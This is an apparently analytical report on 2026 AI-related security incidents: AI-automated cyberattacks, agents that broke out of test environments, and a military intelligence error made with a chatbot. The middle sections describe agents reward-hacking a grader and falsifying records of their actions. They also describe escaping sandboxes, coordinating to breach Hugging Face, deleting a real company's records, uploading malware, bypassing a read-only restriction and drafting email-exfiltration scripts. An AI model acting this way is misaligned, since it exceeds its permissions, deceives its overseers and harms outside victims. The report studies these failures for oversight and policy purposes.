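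The European Commission confirmed that attackers had also used ARTEX to break into its staff, medical and translation systems, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии* (2026). A breach of medical systems can harm the people whose records are in them, even if it doesn't interrupt anyone's treatment.

PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP, came closer to a disaster. Both flaws were about ten years old, and PHP is behind an estimated 70% of websites. American researchers found the flaws with the help of models from OpenAI and Google. When the patches came out on 21 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no attackers using the flaws. Five days later it listed them as under active exploitation and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion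 that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*).

Remotely exploitable flaws in software this common are close to what Halstead and Righetti call "elite exploits", which were the scarce component of the destructive worms of 2017. Researchers found these flaws before criminals did, so the patch and the public warning came out together. Otherwise, criminals would have had a zero-day on a large part of the web. AI is known to have helped the researchers find the flaws, but its role in the attacks is less clear. Hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online after the patches, and the security community had to check each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

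### The November warnings

The FBI said in its alert of 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The clearest harm in the alert is the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) notes that the FBI named no hospital or government department as a confirmed victim.

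After compromising a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, attackers targeted more than 2,250 of its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, the largest number in the alert. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) says the compromise "enabled access" to the accounts, but IBTimes UK says the figure counts attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. Until someone counts the actual break-ins, it is safer to treat the figure as a count of attempts.

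Three days later Google made a stronger claim than it had in September, reporting that attackers had automated both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Its analysts had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that the operator had left open to the internet. The system analyzed new security patches for popular web applications, identified the flaw each one fixed, and attacked sites that had not installed the patch. The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operator had clearly broken into at least one system.

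Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* (2026) points out that Google's evidence shows an interest in French media, entertainment and education sites but does not establish how many of them the system breached. Comments in Russian do not prove who the operator was.

Google's claim covers only finding flaws and getting in, and the operator had separate scripts for what came afterwards. Some press coverage overstated this. EuroZprávy.cz, a Czech news site, called the attack probably the world's first fully automated cyberattack. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in another three to six months, between mid-February and mid-May 2027. *AI Hacking Incidents* already lists 25 attacks that AI ran on its own, so it and Google evidently define autonomous attacks differently.

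The Swiss cases are the most relevant to a serious incident because some of the victims ran critical infrastructure. On 26 November Florian Schütz, director of Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, said that attackers had used AI agents in five confirmed cases, the country's first. Four of the five attacks succeeded, including two of the three against critical infrastructure operators, and there were no major disruptions. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) adds that nobody has named the victims or identified the attackers.

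CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* states that the targets included suppliers of electricity, water and telecommunications. However, cash.ch's *Erste Cyberangriffe auf kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur mit KI-Agenten* (2026) mentions electricity and drinking water only as examples of critical infrastructure, and the agency says only that the operators came from at least two sectors. A break-in at a water company also doesn't mean that the attackers reached the pumps. Most such companies also have an ordinary office network, and the attackers may never have got beyond it.

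Italy's incident-response team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published similar findings in the same week. The Italian team had seen agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours. The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some of these attacks had knocked internet-facing services offline, and others had left the attackers with a foothold for later. Because attackers could still use those footholds, the absence of damage so far may not last.

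### The sceptics' evidence

Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, has the best figures supporting the sceptical view. His team tracks cyber-extortion, in which attackers demand money to unlock files or keep stolen data private. It counted about 1,500 cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and roughly 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. None of the incidents it analysed was a fully automated attack coordinated by AI. *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, recounts these findings from a Financial Times analysis. The growth began well before AI agents could hack anything, so AI cannot explain most of it.

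Extortion is hard to automate completely, though, because somebody has to negotiate with the victim and collect the money. A gang could leave every technical step to AI agents and still not count as fully automated. The finding is therefore good evidence that AI has not replaced the gangs, but much weaker evidence about how far AI has changed the way they break in.

The NCSC's annual review supports this. None of the AI use that the agency observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). But the review covers the year to 31 August 2026, and the agency dates the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, so the review cannot show how common AI-run attacks have since become. In later guidance, the agency still describes the weaknesses as old ones, so the finding about new classes of attack seems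 to have held up.

Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who helped stop WannaCry, thinks that most criminals have little use for sophisticated methods. He says they gain nothing from style and will not pay to develop a zero-day if phishing gets them in for free. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary criminals will build elite exploits, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will use the cheap AI agents of late 2026, which mostly try the easy ways in and cost about as much per victim as a restaurant meal.

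Robert Lee, who runs the industrial-security company Dragos, is also often sceptical in this debate. He thinks talk of AI acting entirely by itself distracts people from attacks that are already happening. But like Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, he expects deaths, though for different reasons. He considers it a safe prediction that cyberattacks on industrial equipment will kill people, with human hackers using AI to understand equipment that once took years of specialist training to learn.

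Someone can accept nearly all of the sceptics' claims about autonomy and still expect a serious incident. Autonomy matters a great deal in deciding whether an attack falls under California's cyberattack clause, but it has much less effect on the harm to patients when an attack cuts a hospital's power.

### Why there has been no catastrophe

The simplest explanation is that very few break-ins of any kind become catastrophes. A 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for weeks, and Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost at £1.9 billion, well above California's billion-dollar threshold. Suppose that about one of that year's 7,100 extortion cases cost that much. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 92 attacks in which AI did at least part of the work. If each had the same one-in-7,100 chance, the probability of at least one billion-dollar loss among them would be about 1.3%.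 If we instead count individual victims and assume there were 1,000, the probability rises to about 13%.

This estimate is crude because it rests on a single expensive event and assumes that AI-run attacks are as dangerous as the average extortion case. They could be less dangerous, since many were quick raids on websites. But the estimate does show that the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, because there would probably have been none yet even if AI-run attacks were as dangerous as ordinary ones.

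The choice of targets lowers the risk further. The FBI found that ARTEX works especially well on neglected systems such as supplier portals and old applications, which tend to hold data and passwords. To hurt people physically, an attacker usually has to reach the equipment that runs a power station or factory and understand it well enough to make it do something dangerous. Russian hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In 2017, attackers linked to Russia got into the safety systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant may have escaped a major accident only because their malware unexpectedly shut it down. Lee worries that AI can now help less specialised attackers study a plant's documentation, and that Russian groups could use a model to build on what they learned from earlier operations.

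Most attackers also have no reason to want a catastrophe. Spies want to stay unnoticed, and criminals want money. Criminals now also steal access to AI models. Amazon's decoy systems recorded AI agents searching for the keys to commercial models and using the stolen keys to run more searches. Mandiant has dealt with cases in which thieves ran up as much as $1 million in charges on a victim's cloud account, which is a thousandth of the Californian threshold.

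Some attackers do want to cause physical damage and are willing to target medical supplies. In the autumn of 2026, hackers targeted refrigeration equipment in European supermarkets and blood banks, and the French authorities accused Iran, according to EuroZprávy.cz. The Czech report does not connect those attacks with AI. Hutchins adds that China, Russia and the United States stockpile tools for future use, so outsiders see only the ones they have chosen to use.

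Finally, victims recover by restoring systems from backups and cancelling stolen passwords, often with expert help. This works well as long as the attacks are spread out. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that the NCSC gave support in 337 incidents in its last reporting year, or between six and seven a week. If a campaign like the one that breached about 100 companies hit only British firms, and all of them needed help in the same week, it could produce about fifteen times the usual load.

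The reasonable worst case for Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, is an attack with an AI component that accidentally gets out of hand and breaks through weak infrastructure worldwide, like a faster WannaCry or NotPetya. In his scenario, ambulances turn back and shops cannot take payments. He does not think the attack would need to be fully automated. Attackers' lack of a catastrophic motive has been one of the main reasons for the calm so far, but this scenario does not require one.

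### Attack and defence

The calm is less likely to last if AI helps attackers more than defenders. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Fortune that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit, while defence has not sped up. An organisation has to test a patch before installing it, or risk breaking its own systems. Yang thinks the imbalance could be temporary, because AI may eventually install patches safely by itself.

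Dave Chismon of the NCSC is less optimistic about the timing. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he argues that the obstacle is mostly organisational. Better models help both attackers and defenders, but only attackers can use them carelessly. An attacker loses very little if their agent crashes a server. If a hospital's defensive agent disconnects the wrong server, it may harm a patient, so the hospital's managers want proof that each automated action is safe.

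A small calculation shows why speed matters so much. Suppose that defenders are equally likely to detect and stop an intrusion in any given hour, and that they take R hours on average. If the attackers need T hours to reach their goal, the chance of stopping them in time is

1 − e^(−T/R)

If defenders take 24 hours on average to respond, they stop 95% of attacks that take three days but only 12% of those that take three hours, the time given in the FBI's alert. To stop half of the three-hour attacks, they would have to cut their average response to about 4.3 hours, which would be hard for a company with no security staff on duty overnight. These figures are only illustrative, and an attack does not end when the intruder gains privileged access.

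The agents are noisy, which helps defenders. Google says that attackers currently trade stealth for speed and leave plenty of recognisable traces. This noise lowers R in the formula, but it mainly helps organisations that have people or automated systems monitoring around the clock, and Google expects the attacks to become stealthier. Italy's agency already warns that each action by itself can look like normal traffic.

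Defenders can also use the same models first, as the researchers did with PHP2Shell. A British government project that uses AI to search official code for flaws found hundreds of potential problems in its pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Finding flaws early is probably the defenders' best advantage, because they have access to their own code and can fix a problem before an attacker knows about it, but this only helps if someone installs the fix.

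Patching would not stop all of these attacks. Google and the Swiss agency both stress known flaws that victims have not patched, but according to the NCSC's November guidance, as summarised in UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, attackers mostly get in through weak passwords and badly configured systems, the result of years of neglect. A software patch cannot fix a guessable password, but the remedies are cheap and well known. An organisation that requires a second login step and takes unnecessary systems off the internet will block many of these agents.

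The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to benefit most from defensive AI and those with old technology and little money to fall behind. A large bank may well be safer in 2028 than it is now, but a small water company or a rural hospital may not be, and an attack on either of those could kill people. The NCSC also thinks criminals will probably use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

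## General-purpose agents that act outside their task

An AI agent can also break into a computer system without being asked. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, during a test that was supposed to stay inside OpenAI. Anthropic has disclosed four smaller cases. Nobody at either company wanted these break-ins, which separates them from attacks directed by people.

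### The 2020 argument

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that warning shots were unlikely. His argument assumed that the few systems able to frighten people but too weak to take over would choose to wait. The exception he found most plausible was a system that attempted a takeover with perhaps a 1% chance of success because it had little to gain from waiting. He put the probability of something like this at about 5%.

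Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that trouble would start with much more ordinary systems. AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers would desert. Some would cover up what they had done. He expected such failures to stay rare, with a high-profile one every so often. He gave only a 10–20% probability to the scenario behind Kokotajlo's argument, in which every AI system wants to take over the world and people see nothing frightening until an attempt fails.

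The events of 2026 look much more like Christiano's forecast. Agents misbehaved during routine work, long before any of them could take over anything. The closest match to embezzlement is probably a case that Hindustan Times dates to December 2025, when researchers working with ROME, an agent model linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, saw agents try to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Agents in the July attack also did some covering up by falsifying records of their actions, though mostly to fool an automated marking program.

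The rate also fits fairly well. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of AI systems escaping control, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. That is about 340 in a month, still few for the amount of work agents now do. The publicity around Hugging Face may also have prompted people to report cases they would have ignored in the spring.

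None of this refutes Kokotajlo's argument, which was about systems that aim to take over. The published evidence suggests that these agents were trying to get a better test score, and a system waiting for a chance to take over would look well behaved.

Another reason to doubt that every such system would wait long enough is that the most overconfident one would act first. Suppose 100 systems each estimate how many years of preparation a takeover needs. If the right answer is 10 and their estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 years, the lowest will be about 2.5 years on average. The first attempt would then come far too early and probably fail in public. This argument holds only if the estimates are independent, and 100 copies of one model might all make the same accurate estimate.

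Christiano also thought that developers would gradually eliminate the visible failures, and that the only ones left might then come from patient, treacherous systems. If so, the earlier failures would help only as far as people were willing to generalise from them. It is too early to test that part of his forecast.

### How a test score leads to a break-in

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so training also reinforces any unintended way of getting a high score. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) illustrates it with an old boat-racing game, in which an AI player kept collecting the same targets and never finished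 the course.

Modern agents can find much more elaborate routes. OpenAI's August technical report describes an agent that had to recreate some software without seeing the original. The agent used a flaw in the testing set-up to reach the original and copied it into its answer. Another agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time from there. Both agents received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

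The second example shows why this is hard to train away. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but its training runs are so large that it misses some. When a task has no legitimate solution, any reward the model gets is for cheating. Developers also want agents to find clever shortcuts, so they cannot punish every unexpected method.

Reward hacking inside a sealed test does no damage to outsiders, but it becomes dangerous when the agent has tools, a network connection and plenty of time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI had already paused internal access to one long-running model because it failed in ways the company's tests had not captured. The post came out on 20 July, the same day OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack.

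Large numbers make rare behaviour almost certain to appear somewhere. If 20,000 agents are running and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000

or about 86%. One is enough if it leaves a message that the others can read. The numbers are only illustrative, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents in the July tests.

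Monitoring is the last safeguard, and it tends to catch problems late because agents produce far more text than people can read. OpenAI had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly on internal coding work and much less on research tests like the one in July.

This account of the causes comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its researchers reviewed old training records from a run that contributed to the main model in the attack. They found that agents tried to probe systems outside their task more often as the run went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common. These findings support the explanation, but no outside group has published a check of it.

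### The Hugging Face breach

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never planned to release. The rest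 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The incident began with tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These were 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an unsolved task left a request for help on a shared internal service for software packages. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages there. The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the same service, which had its own outside connection.

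### What the agents were after

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. The early explanation, that they were looking for answers to the test, is only partly right. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had cheated.

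OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

The missing check may also have hidden earlier cheating. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to break into through the intended flaw, yet OpenAI's models had at some point produced correct answers for 78% of the tasks. Either the estimate is too high or the models got some of those answers without using the intended flaw.

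The agents were surprisingly well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the group. On the morning of 11 July, an agent found a way to extract private information from a Hugging Face server. By then, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack.

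Several agents stated plainly in their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted the same problem but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. These records contradict Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Whether or not an agent has a mind, its training had clearly given it enough information to describe the boundary, but describing it rarely changed what the agent did.

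One exception was an agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after a third objected that this would be social engineering, meaning tricking a person. The objection was odd because the agents were already deep inside someone else's servers. Wijk and colleagues found only between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

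About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. All the falsifications the investigators found were small trials aimed at the imaginary check in the scoring program. Deception aimed at people was rarer and weaker, though one agent disguised a malicious code change at Hugging Face as a temporary diagnostic.

These findings are good evidence about the general course of events and weaker evidence about details. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. OpenAI could also redact the published report, although the investigators say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

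### Damage and detection

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems, and gained full control of at least one machine. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. They also downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public areas of the site. Outside Hugging Face, they used an account at another company to store stolen material and took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal.

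OpenAI suffered damage too. Agents crashed its package service on 4 July and took administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

The company had several chances to stop the attack before it started:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue.
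- On 5 July, after the crash, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. They rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July.

The agents escaped onto the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Detection took 12 days from the new escape, nine days from the first theft of data from Hugging Face's servers, and almost eight weeks from the unauthorised internet access in late May.

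By then the attack had been over for a week. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but most had already stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process killed them, so the most dangerous phase of the attack may have ended by accident.

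Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but could not identify the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI.

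OpenAI claims that its current monitoring software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents' reasoning was remarkably frank. But OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from this attack, so detecting the same attack is an easy test. People also received the 27 June alert in time but decided that it did not matter.

### Other cases

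Anthropic's four cases, which Hindustan Times summarises, all happened during cybersecurity tests in which the company had mistakenly left its models connected to the internet:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside organisation's system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
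- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

The second case can be explained without reward hacking. The agent was attacking roughly what its testers had asked it to attack, but at the wrong company. A better-behaved model would have noticed the mistake, and a network without an outside connection would have kept the attack from reaching that company. This case also involved the clearest destruction, because someone lost their records.

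In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models had taken 19 social engineering actions to get results in its own tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents that objected to sending one email in July therefore don't reliably show how these models behave. Nineteen actions are too few to rank the two companies, especially without knowing whether both models had the same opportunities.

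A stranger case became public in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) adds that the agents were doing timed web research and had bypassed a restriction meant to let them read sites but not write to them. They used the wiki to trade answers and methods for getting past safeguards.

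The episode caused almost no harm, but outside researchers published it before OpenAI did. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such events. Any list of known cases is therefore incomplete, and probably overrepresents those in which a victim complained.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a near miss from a few weeks earlier. After a reset of its context (the working record of what it has been doing), an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. If so, a safety measure caused the behaviour, and this pathway has at least one cause other than the pursuit of a score.

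### Containment failure or loss of control

The more reassuring reading is that companies ran dangerous tests in poorly isolated environments. A lot of evidence supports this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them. Anthropic connected its models to the internet by mistake. OpenAI also found in early experiments that its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

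Customers may well run more than a hundred times as many agents as OpenAI's testers do, which would offset the hundredfold reduction. Most customers do not ask for hacking, which should lower the risk much further. But OpenAI's social media example shows that an agent can seize control of a machine even during a routine office task.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes the other view. He told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, and that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and then came back and took over a large part of OpenAI. His account of what happened at OpenAI seems overstated. OpenAI says the agents controlled one research cluster, and that some of those involved on 19 July ran on a different model in a separate test. But those agents regained administrator access with keys and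 code that the earlier ones had left behind, which is worrying because removing one group of agents does not remove what they have stored.

In July OpenAI could stop its agents but could not direct or constrain them. The agents worked together to deceive the scoring program instead of doing their assigned tasks, and they were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild. Staff began shutting down the tests soon after they investigated the alert of 19 July. By 23 July they had reportedly shut down every workload using that family of models, except for one little-used version that they found six days later.

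The July breach was therefore a real but mild and temporary loss of control. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but for almost two weeks it did not know that it needed to. Being able to stop an agent gives no practical control over it while nobody is watching it.

Both readings can describe the same break-ins, because an agent confined to computers can only get out through a hole in its confinement, but they predict different futures. If the main problem is poor containment, break-ins should become rare once companies fix their test environments. If it is that training produces agents that look for holes, new cases should keep appearing through new holes, and more often as models get better at finding them.

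The evidence so far slightly favours the second prediction. The agents found a second way out after OpenAI closed the first, and the email scripts appeared after the company had announced its repairs. But OpenAI didn't understand what it was dealing with when it closed the first way out, and the scripts never ran, so they harmed nobody. If a company that reported its failures promptly went a year without another break-in, that would be good evidence for the reassuring reading.

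A proper investigation could settle some of this sooner. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants independent investigators to ask after such an event, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which training runs produced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI covered none of these three. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the breach was a "major warning shot" and might be the last one. There would be no later warning if future agents hid their plans better, an outcome that both Kokotajlo and Christiano worried about.

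### Harm through hacking

In all the cases with an outside victim, the agents did their damage by hacking. They stole credentials, entered servers, deleted records or planted malicious software. This pathway therefore overlaps heavily with malware and with intrusions by people. Mythos 5's package was malware by any ordinary definition, and Hugging Face treated the July attack as a crime for the first week. The pathways differ in whether somebody intended the attack, which a victim often cannot tell.

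The overlap helps to explain why the harm has been small. OpenAI and Anthropic have together disclosed roughly seven break-ins, counting each outside organisation or group of accounts once. If each had the one-in-7,100 chance of a billion-dollar loss used earlier for ordinary extortion cases, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 0.1%. The true figure was probably lower, because agents trying to raise a test score have no reason to demand a ransom or wreck a factory. One agent in the July attack decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers on ethical grounds.

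Machine makes the same point by comparing AI agents with human saboteurs. In the week before the wiki story broke, saboteurs in Germany attacked a substation near Cologne and knocked 4,200 megawatts of generating capacity offline. No AI agent acting outside its task is known to have done anything remotely as destructive.

But an agent can cause damage without having a destructive goal. OpenAI's package service went down on 4 July because so many agents were using it, though nobody had set out to crash it. The same accident in a hospital's prescription system or a bank's payment system would hurt people who had nothing to do with AI research. Russell thinks similar losses of control could easily happen in financial markets. Several American banks are reportedly restricting what their own agents can access and reviewing how they would stop those agents.

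If such an accident caused enough harm to meet the threshold in California's law, it would probably also meet the law's conditions on conduct, unlike an attack that a gang closely supervised. The July agents evaded their developer's control and hacked without human oversight.

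## Mistakes by AI in high-stakes decisions

An AI system can contribute to a disaster by giving a wrong answer about something dangerous to someone who relies on it in a hurry. This can happen without an attack or an agent breaking its instructions. In the spring of 2026, a mistake like this reportedly brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese ship.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) first reported that the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship during the Iran war because of a false report produced with AI. The report said the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced it with a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the use of AI when they looked at the report more closely shortly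 before the operation, and they called the operation off.

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, used AI first to interpret intelligence about the ship's manifest (its list of cargo) and then to put the conclusion into the standard format of an intelligence report. The formatting probably mattered a lot, because officers are used to trusting documents in that format and this one looked like any other.

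This account comes entirely from anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four of them said the military moved towards an interception, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were in the air. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

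Later coverage repeats CNN's account, and no outlet appears to have confirmed it independently. The closest on-the-record support came earlier, in May, when Lieutenant General Michael Conley told Congress that his Air Force special operations troops had used AI "bots" on top secret intelligence during the Iran war. The bots produced a less classified version within seconds, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). His testimony makes CNN's account more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

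CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Other outlets' accounts differ on where the chatbot got its classified material. Ynetnews says the system drew on signals intelligence in government databases, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst entered it. If Ynetnews is right, the chatbot was probably not an ordinary public one. Some outlets also exaggerated the incident. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says the US nearly attacked the ship, but CNN's sources described a boarding.

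The ship continued its voyage, so this was a near miss. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the result "merely a misuse of resources". It is hard to say how bad a boarding would have been. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting. A forced boarding during a war is riskier than a search that China had agreed to, but a diplomatic crisis still seems much more likely than a war with China.

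The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. AI probably leads them to make such mistakes faster and more often. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

### How errors get past people

The expected number of dangerous errors is roughly

N × e × u × d

N is the number of AI answers that people use, e is the share that contain an important error, u is the share of those errors that nobody catches, and d is the share of uncaught errors that lead to something dangerous.

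The US military already uses AI on a large scale. More than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform, and had sent it tens of millions of prompts within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. If they sent 30 million prompts, one answer in 100 was wrong in an important way, people missed one in ten of those errors, and one missed error in 10,000 fed into something like an armed operation, there would have been three dangerous errors in five months. These three rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

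A model that made a tenth as many errors would cut the expected number from three to 0.3, but only if people checked its answers as carefully as before. If they stopped checking altogether, u would rise from one in ten to one, and the expected number would be back at three. People may well check less. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The article also cites a Princeton paper in which a popular chatbot's default style made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

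Speed makes checking harder. Intelligence officials told CNN that adopting AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster. Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that AI has vastly accelerated the "kill chain", the sequence from identifying a target to destroying it.

However, people tend to check more when the stakes are obvious. Someone rechecked the report on the ship just before an armed boarding. This tendency is the main reason to expect that most errors of this kind will stop short of catastrophe. It offers less protection when a decision looks routine to the people making it, such as one air strike among hundreds. A source familiar with military policy told CNN that there is no real guidance on how having a human involved will prevent civilian casualties.

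### Many users of one model

Errors become more dangerous when many organisations rely on the same model. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to read scans, and any given model has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it miss a certain kind of tumour. If the hospitals use 100 different models with unrelated flaws, on average one hospital will miss these tumours, and the chance that all of them do is practically zero. If they share one model, the average is the same, but there is a 99% chance that no hospital has the problem and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

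Sharing a model also weakens second opinions. If two independent models are each wrong once in 100 cases, both are wrong on the same case once in 10,000. Two copies of one model could both be wrong almost once in 100. Real systems fall in between, because two hospitals may give the same model different data and instructions, while models from different companies learn from much of the same text and so share some mistakes.

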